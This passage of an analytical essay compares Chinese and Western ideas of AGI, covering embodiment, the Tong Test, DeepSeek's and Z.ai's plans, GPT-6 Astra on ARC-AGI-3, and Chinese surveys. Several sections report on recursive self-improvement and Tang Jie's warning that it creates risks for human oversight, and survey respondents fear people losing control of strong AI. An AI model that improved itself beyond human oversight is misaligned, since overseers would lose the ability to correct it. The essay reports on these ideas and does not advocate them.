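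That part of the test measures whether a system notices a problem that nobody has pointed out, which most AI exams don't. But an agent trained to move cups away from edges would pass without caring about safety in general. The argument for unlimited tasks is weaker. Peng and colleagues reason that if *N* tasks don't make a system general, *N* + 1 won't either. The same reasoning would prove that no number of grains makes a heap. Unlimited tasks are also easy to produce, since moving the cup by a millimetre creates a new one. Peng and colleagues accept that examiners can use only a finite sample in practice, so the result depends on how examiners choose it.

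The Tong Test paper is a proposal and reports no scores for any agent. The NESS (2023), a sceptics' blog, objected that it listed features of AGI without quite laying out an operational test. Goertzel told Mindplex, in *The Tong test for AGI*, that such tests are useful tools as long as nobody treats them as definitive measurements. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) objects that the test still reduces an agent to a static profile, and proposes giving it problems it cannot yet solve to see whether it develops new concepts. This criticism is central to a definition based on learning. The Tong Test does include a score for learning, but an agent's progress over time may reveal more than its level on one day.

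### When the body comes in

Other senior scientists agree that AGI needs contact with the physical world but disagree about when. According to Qian, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, describes three stages: language models first interact with people, AI agents then interact with a virtual world, and embodied AI finally interacts with the physical world. Zhang objects to treating thought as separable from the body and its surroundings. Tong Tong's simulated town belongs to his second stage, whereas Peng and colleagues accept a virtual body as a form of embodiment.

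Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodied interaction last. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, thinks embodied AI is crucial for machines to understand the physical world, but he expects large models to remain the foundation for everything that follows, including robots. Zhu, by contrast, thinks enlarging such models can't lead to AGI.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory separate from Zhu's institute, predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. A robot with a good world model could predict that pulling a tablecloth will bring down the glasses, and so avoid pulling it. A planner with a world model searches through possible states of the world, rather than through possible steps in words as a language model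 does when it reasons before answering. The Academy describes the change as a move from predicting the next word to predicting "the next state of the world".

The Academy's products are more varied than this prediction suggests. *From Wudao to Wujie* (HyperAI, 2026) reports that it showed embodied agents at its June 2026 conference. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* ("AI evolution accelerates as agents enter practical use"; Zheng, 2026) reports that it also released four software agents. One helps doctors interpret heart scans, and another, AREX, is meant to assist with research from the first literature search to the finished paper. So the Academy is working on the automated research that American labs favour as well as on world models.

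### Qian's loop

Qian joins these ideas into a loop in which a system perceives the world through several senses, uses a world model to predict what its actions will do, acts through a body, and learns from the result. A robot folding a shirt, for example, would predict how the cloth will fall, pull a sleeve, see that it has bunched up, and correct its movement and its model of cloth. Qian takes this outline from Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, who described giving an AI "brain" hands and feet and feeding the results of its actions back into the model. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a system needs such new experience to surpass people, because existing data, however vast, contain only what people have already expressed.

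This is also a form of self-improvement, but it is slower than the kind American labs have in mind, because a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a shirt falling, while software can test ideas quickly. Qian sees the chip shortage as one reason for the theory's appeal in China.

The loop is her synthesis, and she acknowledges that China has "no single consensus path" to AGI. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in bodies. Zhipu treats coding agents as central, even though its chief executive supplied the outline of the loop. Yao and Zhu disagree about large models, and Zhang Bo and Zhou put last the step that Zhu puts first. *General Framework of AI Agents*, a Chinese opinion paper, uses a large language model to reason for both software agents and robots, which is closer to Yao's view. Each part of the loop has several prominent supporters, but few of them have endorsed the whole.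 They do agree that language alone is not enough and that an AI will at some point have to learn from acting in the world.

### What CSET found in the research papers

Speeches by famous scientists may not reflect what laboratories work on, so researchers at CSET examined scientific papers for a 2023 study. They drew up Chinese and English search terms for a dozen topics, including embodiment, memory, reasoning and brain-inspired AI, and searched academic databases and the internet. Experts selected the relevant papers, and the team used those papers' authors and funding codes to find more. They ended up with 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors. They concluded that China's research towards general AI was genuine and widely shared. Five Beijing institutions accounted for 70% of the papers by CSET's count, but that figure adds together each institution's total,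 so it counts joint papers more than once.

The collection shows that such research exists on a large scale, but not how common it is. The team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications and acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. It also searched for work modelled on human thinking and gave little attention to language models, so its figures can't show which approach Chinese scientists prefer.

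In 2025, Hannas and colleagues asked more narrowly what Chinese scientists think is wrong with language models as a route to AGI. They collected statements by leading scientists and searched for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses, including false statements, poor reasoning and a lack of contact with the physical world. Zhu is an author of at least six of the 24. Several others propose better ways to prompt or fine-tune language models, which suggests that some of these researchers still want to improve them.

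Zhu's outright rejection of language models appears to be at one end of a range, and many of his colleagues simply doubt that the models will be enough on their own. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, thinks that there is still much to gain from making models larger, but that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy, wants to combine statistical models with embodiment and brain-inspired AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building on "spiking" networks, whose artificial neurons exchange timed pulses as nerve cells do. Brain-inspired AI need not be embodied, since a program could copy the brain's signals without having a body. In a separate commentary, CSET finds that China is funding several routes to AGI at once, including large language models.

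### The same doubts in the West

Little of this is unique to China. Zhu says he has argued for "small data" since 2010, and he did so in the United States until 2020. Peng and colleagues rely heavily on Western psychology, including studies in which language models did worse than children on tests of cause and effect. Shen Xiangyang, a former Microsoft executive, credited his doubts about ChatGPT to the American critic Gary Marcus. Google DeepMind is also building world models.

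LeCun is the best-known Western critic. Hannas and colleagues cite his view, from when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that models like ChatGPT won't reach human intelligence. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposed an agent with a world model and built-in motives, both of which Zhu also wants. LeCun puts more weight than Zhu on learning by observation, as an infant does when it watches objects fall, and less on giving the agent a body from the start. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

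Other Western scientists take intermediate or opposing positions. Goertzel thinks language models can't produce human-level AGI on their own but could be a promising component, which is close to Tang's view. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, finds it plausible that the brain itself learns by predicting. A survey in California would find most of the positions that Hannas and colleagues found in Beijing.

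### Language models in late 2026

Critics made many of these arguments when GPT-4 was new, and some are weaker now. Zhu said that large models lack causal and mathematical reasoning, but language models now routinely work out why an AI research experiment failed and fix it. That takes some causal reasoning, whatever the mechanism. The 2025 profile in *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu* reported that American sceptics had grown louder as progress slowed. Since then, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led a growing share of the company's AI research.

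Today's models also learn from more than text. Developers let them attempt programming and other tasks on a computer, check the results and reinforce what worked. The resulting improvement supports the embodied view that learning comes from acting and receiving feedback, but undermines its claim that this requires a body. For some purposes, a computer's command line may be a sufficient environment.

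Defenders of the embodied view can reasonably reply that the models' greatest successes are in software, where feedback is quick and a mistake breaks nothing. A nurse who has to turn a frail patient has neither advantage. A child also needs far less data than a language model to learn to speak. And people chose the problems in Anthropic's experiments, whereas Peng and colleagues require an agent to find its own. But a lack of self-chosen goals may not be a defect, since most employers would rather have a system that waits for instructions.

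Yao and Zhu now disagree about how much physical experience a model needs after it has learned from text and video. If a few weeks of practice can turn a large model into a competent household robot, Yao is right that the body can come last. Zhu has the better theory if the robot keeps failing in unfamiliar homes until it has had a long period of physical learning, like a child's. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of agent the same amount of practice in a home that neither has seen and counting the chores each one learns.

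## AGI as a company goal in China, and the case for deployment first

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, also puts embodiment last. He expects AI to take over AI research first, so his plan is closer to Anthropic's than to Zhu's. Several other Chinese founders say they are aiming for AGI, although they mean different things by it. Other people in China, including officials, scholars and some company heads, think that spreading useful AI through the economy matters more than reaching AGI. Foreign writers often merge these two positions into one "Chinese view" and conclude either that China is racing to AGI or that it has no interest in it.

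### Liang Wenfeng's staircase

Liang's remarks at a four-hour investor meeting reached the Chinese press in July 2026. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the state-owned business outlet Yicai cited a transcript. The Chinese outlet called elsewhere collected 52 of the remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?") and warned that the wording may differ slightly from the original. His overall argument is therefore safer to rely on than any single phrase. It also matches his public statement in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Liang had reason to impress investors, but he also told them that he doesn't intend to maximise profit, which few founders would say merely to please them.

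He compares progress toward AGI to a staircase. Last year's step was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This year's step is agents. The next is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from one's work. A new bookkeeper told once that a client wants invoices on the first of the month will remember it, but a language model must be given that fact again, along with everything else about the job, each time it starts a task. Liang thinks it is almost impossible to supply all of that, and that this is why AI can't yet replace employees. He wouldn't call a model "next-generation" unless it could learn continually, and he admits that nobody has found a good way to make one do so.

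After continual learning, Liang expects a "gradual singularity", in which a model can do everything people can do, including developing more advanced AI. He expects embodied AI only after that, but thinks intelligence may well end up embodied because ordinary people need labour, not a computer. Qian's finding that DeepSeek shows no clear interest in embodied AI therefore seems right for its current research but not for its long-term plan.

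This definition is based on the work a system can do, but it also requires the system to learn. A system whose makers had trained it separately for every job would count as AGI under OpenAI's Charter. Liang doubts that anyone could build such a system, because nobody can write down everything an employee learns at work. His claim that AI no longer lacks taste or intuition is less convincing, because in Anthropic's own tests its models' judgement still falls well short of a good researcher's.

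Liang has set much else aside to concentrate on this plan. He isn't interested in video generation or world models, which he thinks have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He calls multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, a component that matters mainly to consumers. DeepSeek's staff treat even hallucinations, false statements made up by models, as a product problem to solve later. Coding agents take priority over agents for medicine or finance.

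Those priorities conflict with the Beijing Academy's expectation that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026. They are also hard to reconcile with Qian's report that in 2025 Liang named multimodality as one of DeepSeek's three bets on AGI, the others being natural language and mathematics with coding. Liang may have changed his mind, or the note-taker may have simplified a longer answer.

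Liang wants the next model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own developers, which he calls the fastest way to AGI. He considers products for everyone else by-products. The company put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them last year, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. A second collection of the remarks, iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting revealed"), shows that he still believes in making models larger. DeepSeek doesn't train bigger models only because it lacks the computing power. He hopes to cut the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power.

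ChinaTalk reads Liang as arguing that automated learning inevitably leads to general intelligence. Liang may be right, but he says himself that nobody yet knows how to build the next step toward it.

### What other founders mean by AGI

Zhang Peng of Z.ai thinks of AGI as a "brain" that acts on the world and learns from the results. He is more cautious about superintelligence. When the company released GLM-4.6, he said that the idea was too vague to say when it would arrive, and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*.

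His colleague Tang Jie, the company's founder, has since made AGI a more explicit priority, telling staff in an internal letter that Z.ai would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). He listed four technical priorities: long-running tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". The plan overlaps heavily with the research agenda of an American frontier lab.

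Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) of Alibaba looks furthest ahead, treating AGI as a starting point. In September 2025 he gave a keynote in Hangzhou in front of a screen that read "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* credits those words with driving Alibaba's shares to historic levels. Wu is mostly interested in what happens after AGI, when AI working in more and more physical settings would build its own training infrastructure and redesign its own models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would profit from customers who believe him. That is a reason to discount his confidence about superintelligence, though he could still be sincere.

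Qian reports that Yan Junjie, the chief executive of MiniMax, says AGI is inherently multimodal. Liang says nearly the opposite. Their views could be compatible if Yan means that a finished AGI must see and hear, and Liang means only that sight and hearing won't make a model more intelligent. But a company would spend its money differently depending on which view it took.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has talked more about how to make progress in AI than about the end goal. Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he quoted Steve Jobs to argue that making AI more powerful takes "taste" as well as computing power, and that he spoke of models with distinct "worldviews". If he is right, two laboratories with equal computing power could build quite different general systems, and a single AGI score would not show the difference.

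Jacques Thibodeau, who writes about AI safety in China on the website LessWrong, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). He means that their leaders take human-level AI seriously as a goal, but not a superintelligence beyond it. This description fits Zhang and Liang well, but not Wu, who runs one of the largest companies in the group.

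### Recursive self-improvement in autumn 2026

Earlier in 2026, Qian wrote that Chinese laboratories were building something like recursive self-improvement without using the term, but by September they were using it openly.

On 17 September Tang wrote that a minimal loop of recursive self-improvement had begun to run at Z.ai. The company had moved its model GLM-5.3-Flash onto Chinese-made chips in two weeks and raised throughput, the amount of work the chips handle in a given time, to 3.2 times its earlier level. An agent running on a related model, GLM-5.3, did most of the work, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie: the minimal loop of recursive self-improvement has appeared").

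Tang thought the speed mattered less than the checks his engineers had built. After each change, layered tests showed the agent whether the software still worked and whether it had become faster. A task with a reliable check can also be used to train the next model, which can attempt it repeatedly and learn from the results.

Tang said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off, and his example supports this. Making a model run faster frees computing power for other experiments but doesn't make the model more intelligent. The engineers also built the checks, which may be the harder part of the job, and nobody has a comparable check for whether a new research idea is worth a year's work.

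Z.ai nevertheless said in September that it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round, or nearly $3 billion, on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

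Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, sounded less excited. Thibodeau reports that he called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Yao has generally talked about AI in practical terms. In January he wanted models that understand a user's circumstances better, rather than simply more training, and in June he called the AI race a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). The idea is plain in that any laboratory would want its tools to help build better tools, but it is much less obvious whether the gains would compound.

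The fullest Chinese account so far is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere. It divides AI self-improvement into five stages. At first, the AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to improve itself, and later decides what information and experience it needs to do so. In the last stage, it improves its own method of improvement. The paper counts a change as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond one task and passes to the system's successors, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify.

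CNA reports that the researchers gave no timetable. They expect software engineering to move through the stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery. American labs give much the same reason for starting with code. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers also concede that the loop would be pointless if building and testing each new model cost more than the improvement was worth.

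Existing demonstrations are small. Live Science describes one in which a system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Over four rounds, the system tried different training methods, used the results to plan its next experiments, and modestly raised the model's test scores.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the larger idea "nonsense". He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades, and argued that real recursion would require an AI to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. A fully independent loop would need both, as Bentley says, but a laboratory could progress much faster without such a loop if people kept supplying the chips and the tests.

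### The case for deployment first

Gong Ke, who heads the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, thinks that getting practical AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's use of AI on practical development problems with an American pursuit of AGI that he considers philosophical, concerned with human and superhuman existence. Both views come from Qian's summary. Both men are saying what China should do first, which doesn't require them to believe that AGI is impossible.

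AI Plus turns this priority into government policy. Under it, the government asks ministries, local governments and companies to use AI across industry, science and public services. Its targets concern adoption, so a county hospital advances the policy when it starts using two-year-old software that only reads chest scans, while a laboratory that builds a more general system without deploying it does not. Qian suspects that the state supports embodied AI with the low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind. A robot that can reliably lift patients would serve that purpose without general intelligence.

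Some Chinese scholars add an economic argument. Jiang Yuhao made it in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Jiang argued that a new name wouldn't make AI more useful to the economy, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, yet productivity has risen mainly among software developers and data centre operators. Jiang also cites Polanyi's paradox, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A cook, for example, can taste that a sauce needs salt without being able to write a rule for it. In Jiang's view, today's models can handle only explicit and highly repetitive tasks.

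That last claim is out of date, because AI agents now choose and run their own experiments on open research problems, and that work isn't repetitive. The evidence on productivity is more serious, but it doesn't clearly favour deployment. If companies outside the technology industry have gained little from the AI they already use, deploying more of it may not help them much.

Gong and Ren disagree with Liang about what holds the benefits back. Gong and Ren would be right to put deployment first if companies have useful models but lack the data, training or habits to use them. If the models aren't good enough, Liang has the better plan. He thinks an AI that can't learn on the job can't replace an employee, however many offices install it. The answer may differ by industry, because an AI that inspects the same factory part all day needs much less continual learning than one that does the accounts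 of forty clients.

The two approaches also differ in their finances and politics. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng borrows Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside. The introduction to the English translation says that Di considers China's AI industry more resilient than America's, and it calls the American pursuit of superintelligence a costly and risky bet. Spreading cheap AI is the safer investment if superintelligence never arrives, but underinvesting in superintelligence would be a mistake if it did arrive and gave whoever had it a decisive advantage.

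### The Five-Year Plan's wording

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian uses. The phrase follows a call for innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many agents working together). The next sentence calls for developing both general-purpose and industry-specific models, and using valuable applications to drive their improvement.

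The plan's drafters named AGI as something separate from today's large models, which can be read as a sign of ambition. The plan guides policy until 2030, and according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular. A provincial official or the head of a state laboratory can now cite it when asking for AGI funding.

The passage can be read as a weak commitment to AGI because it uses the word "explore" and gives no date or measure of success. The plan's summary also leaves AGI out. Qian cites the analyst Poe Zhao, who finds that the government's AI agenda for 2026 still puts concrete deployment targets ahead of general ambitions. The passage also names several kinds of AI research without ranking them, so it does not commit the government to a particular theory of intelligence.

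Qian takes a middle position and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She thinks scientists are gradually bringing the idea to the leadership. She cites a 2025 speech on AGI in which Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua spoke of agent swarms, and Zhou Bowen's 2024 argument for combining general and specialist models. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also cope with and adjust to its physical surroundings and people.

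Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence, because scientists also borrow from official plans. The 2017 national AI plan already listed swarm intelligence as a research area, so at least that phrase can't have come from a 2025 speech. Zheng's briefing is better evidence, because he has a definite idea of AGI and was speaking to the people who approve such plans, though it doesn't show that they agreed with him.

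The most convincing reading of the passage is that the government has given researchers permission to pursue AGI and asked everyone else to apply AI. Such permission can matter a great deal in China, where laboratories need a political reason for expensive work, but it falls short of a national crash programme.

### Is China racing to AGI?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race between the United States and China "powerful, yet misleading". It argues that American companies are racing, while China's AI strategy serves long-term development. The Five-Year Plan, AI Plus and the remarks by Gong and Ren support that account of the Chinese government's strategy.

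*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI after Anthropic reported on its Mythos model. The best evidence for this view comes from companies. Liang has said how short he wants the American lead to be, Z.ai has set aside a large part of its new money for self-training, and Wu has published a road map beyond AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that Wu's speech challenged the common belief that China cares only about practical applications.

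Much of the dispute over whether China is racing to build AGI disappears once each side specifies whether it means the government or the companies. Some of the companies are racing, but the evidence so far suggests that the government mostly isn't. The state can, however, direct money, electricity and chips to a company it favours. If China's leaders became convinced that AGI was important, they could turn several private efforts into a national one quite quickly.

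Qian predicted that if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the software-based AGI that American labs imagine, because Chinese thinking about AGI leans towards robots and the physical world. By the autumn, that prediction looked weaker than it had in the spring. ByteDance, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have since put money or researchers into self-improving software, which they expect to progress faster than robotics. If Beijing were in a hurry, it might well choose software for the same reason.

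Whether China could win such a race is a separate question, though people often confuse the two. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, December 2026) argued that claims of China catching up often mistake ambitions for achievements. People also generalise from a few star researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

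She also doubts the common assumption that China has an advantage in data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and the large Chinese platforms don't let outsiders collect theirs. Laboratories in both countries therefore start with much the same data, mostly from the Western internet.

These figures are good evidence of China's position but not of its intentions, since a country can be well behind and still be trying to win. Liang's own target implies that he thinks the American lead is more than six months. CNA quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who also puts American companies several months ahead, partly because they have more computing power.

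Yao of Tencent sees a less obvious handicap. He said at a Beijing summit in January that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable, according to ChinaTalk. They can usually work out a proven method within months, but few want to explore long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether these problems can be solved. Continual learning is the step Liang has to take next, so DeepSeek will be a good test of whether Yao's description still holds.

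### What laboratories do and what they call it

A company's reputation may be a poor guide to its work on AI. According to Qian, other Chinese companies regard MiniMax as a business with no AGI ambitions, but in February 2026 it claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May. The doubts about Anthropic's figure also apply to MiniMax's, and the two companies may count code differently. Still, anyone who treats Anthropic's figure as a sign of approaching self-improvement should treat MiniMax's the same way.

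MiniMax didn't describe this work as self-improvement at first, but later in the year its researchers published an article called "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution". According to CNA, they wrote that a newer model could update its memory and build complex skills while it ran training experiments, and that it learned from the resulting experience. The work itself seems to have continued along the same line.

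The Shanghai Innovation Institute went further in practice than MiniMax had, and said as little about AGI. It fed its agents' records back into training, and by its own account its system also found more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days without human direction. An architecture is the basic design of a model, and a better one can advance the whole field. The number alone proves little, because a program can produce new designs quickly and most designs that work in a small model don't improve a large one. Other laboratories adopting even one of the architectures would be much stronger evidence than the system finding a hundred more.

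Work on robots can serve both positions. Local governments have paid for "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some under remote human control and some alone, and record what happens. Officials can justify the camps by the need for workers, while scientists who share Zhang Peng's theory get the physical experience they expect AGI to learn from. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released a "universal brain" for robots and explicitly presented it as a step towards AGI, although a warehouse operator could use the same software without any interest in AGI.

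People can also use the term "AGI" for work that is far less ambitious. In the hobbyists' wiki "Way to AGI", it mostly means a business opportunity. Someone who learns there to build a shopping chatbot is taking part in AI Plus more than in the effort to build general intelligence. An analyst who measured interest in AGI by counting uses of the term would find strong interest among these hobbyists and almost none at the Shanghai institute, when the opposite is true.

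Code, experiments and spending are therefore a better guide than the terms companies use, though companies also choose which of those to publish. The most useful evidence would be how much computing power each laboratory gives to automated research, but few companies anywhere disclose that in detail.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Judging one system by several definitions makes their differences easier to see. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive worlds, like simple video games, that come without instructions. The system must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of these worlds, but in March the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

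Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, which runs every company's model with the same surrounding software. The same model scored 99.9% on a second set-up with OpenAI's own tools for managing context, the information available to a model as it works. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

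It is fair to judge Astra by its better set-up under the Charter's definition, because the Charter speaks of "systems" and an employer would buy the model and its software together. The score shows that Astra can cope with unfamiliar problems, which helps in many jobs. But ARC's worlds aren't paid work, and the score doesn't show whether Astra can do most jobs with little supervision. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's own research agents often needed a person to step in on longer tasks. Astra also has no body, so it can't do physical work. On this evidence, it doesn't meet the Charter's definition, though it would come closer if the definition covered only computer work.

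An ability profile like that of Hendrycks and his colleagues would produce a more favourable answer, because it awards partial credit. Astra would probably do well on reasoning about new problems. Memory, on which GPT-5 scored close to zero, would be harder to judge. Examiners would have to decide whether software that keeps useful information in view counts as the model's own memory or as an external aid. Storing new long-term memories is worth a tenth of the total, so this decision could change Astra's score by up to ten points without any change to the model.

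Zhu would give Astra little credit for either result. ARC's worlds resemble his Tong Test in that the examiners give no instructions. But the designers gave each world a goal, and Astra only has to discover it. Zhu wants an agent with its own goals, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that Astra has any. He might be more interested in how few steps Astra needed to learn each world, although it had already trained on a vast amount of other data.

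Zhang Bo's three stages give a more graded answer, and he would say that Astra has made a lot of progress towards AGI but hasn't reached it. Astra has passed the first stage, interaction with people through language. ARC-AGI-3 belongs to the second, in which an agent acts in a virtual world, and Astra's score on it depends on the set-up. A score of 62.7% suggests an agent still partway through this stage, while 99.9% suggests one that has nearly finished it, at least in worlds this small. The third stage is interaction with the physical world, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

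Astra is not AGI under any of the four definitions, but they differ on which improvements would bring it closer. If OpenAI gave Astra a memory that lasted from one job to the next, its profile would rise and Liang would see the step he has been waiting for, but Zhang would still place it in the second stage. If OpenAI instead put Astra in a robot that could work in unfamiliar homes, Zhang would have what he asked for, and Astra would come closer to meeting the Charter's definition because so much paid work is physical. Zhu would still want to know what the robot did when nobody had given it a task.

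## What surveys and interviews find

Surveys can show how common the views of founders and institute heads are among researchers. Few surveys cover China and the West, most of them are old, and they include very few people known to work at Chinese laboratories. They show a clear difference in views on surveillance, an uncertain difference on competition between China and the West, and little sign that researchers educated in China care less about AI safety.

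### When researchers expect human-level AI

The best-known regional difference is in when researchers expect human-level AI. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave this a 50% chance of happening within about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. "Asia" here includes India, Japan and South Korea as well as China.

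Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within about 120, even though a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The gap was nearly as wide in the 2023 round, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The change of wording therefore moved the date by about 70 years, compared with a gap of 44 years between Asia and North America. Anyone comparing a Chinese forecast with an American one should check that both people answered the same question.

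These dates come from before AI agents could run their own experiments, so they are a poor guide to what either group expects now.

Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* reports on an online questionnaire answered by 1,032 people in China between May and July 2021. It used "strong AI" to cover both superintelligence and AGI, and defined AGI as AI that can complete every task humans can. The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

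Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere, but the comparison they made doesn't support this. They compared the roughly 89% of respondents who chose "after 2120" or an earlier date with an international survey in which the 90% mark for AI researchers fell around 2109. Because "after 2120" has no upper limit, the 89% includes everyone who thinks strong AI will ever arrive. Other writers have since made the error worse by reporting that about 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

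A narrower question gives a better idea of what senior Chinese scientists expected at the time. Zeng and Sun asked 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations which animal an autonomous AI could match by 2030. About 21% chose a fruit fly, 16% a rat and 5% a human. Another 27% thought autonomous AI wouldn't exist by then. The question suits brain-inspired AI, which Zeng builds, better than language models, which can write software but have no obvious animal equivalent.

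### Whether strong AI is desirable and dangerous

More than three-quarters of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought strong AI was possible, and 77% thought people should develop it. Yet 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% must have supported developing strong AI despite considering it an existential risk.

The question's wording helps explain this combination. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, not how large the risk is, so people who put it at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both answer yes. Respondents also had large benefits in mind. In their own words, they most often mentioned replacing or extending human abilities and so raising productivity. Their most common worry was that people would be unable to control strong AI.

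Among the scientists with honours, 79% wanted strong AI and 72% saw an existential risk, both slightly higher than in the whole sample. Across the whole sample, people outside AI were more likely to see such a risk than people in the field. Scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least keen on developing strong AI, though 64% still favoured it.

Only about 29% of the respondents worked in AI, as scholars or developers. Zeng and Sun recruited partly through friends' groups on WeChat, which probably brought in people already interested in the subject. Even so, the survey shows that many people in China were concerned about existential risk more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

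A later survey seems to contradict it. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose a threat to the human race, and 64% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

Differences between the questions could explain much of the gap between 68% and 17%. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, which includes superintelligence, while Corvino and Li asked about AI in general. Only half of Corvino and Li's students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than people. When the students ranked the risks from AI itself, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. The two rankings are compatible because a student may consider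 extinction the worst thing AI could do and still think nuclear war more likely.

Students at these universities may later work in China's laboratories and ministries, but they are not AI researchers, and many study other subjects. Their answers are at best indirect evidence of what researchers think.

### A pause and regulation

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng's centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, then surveyed opinion in China. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people up to 4 April. About 27% supported the pause, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect.

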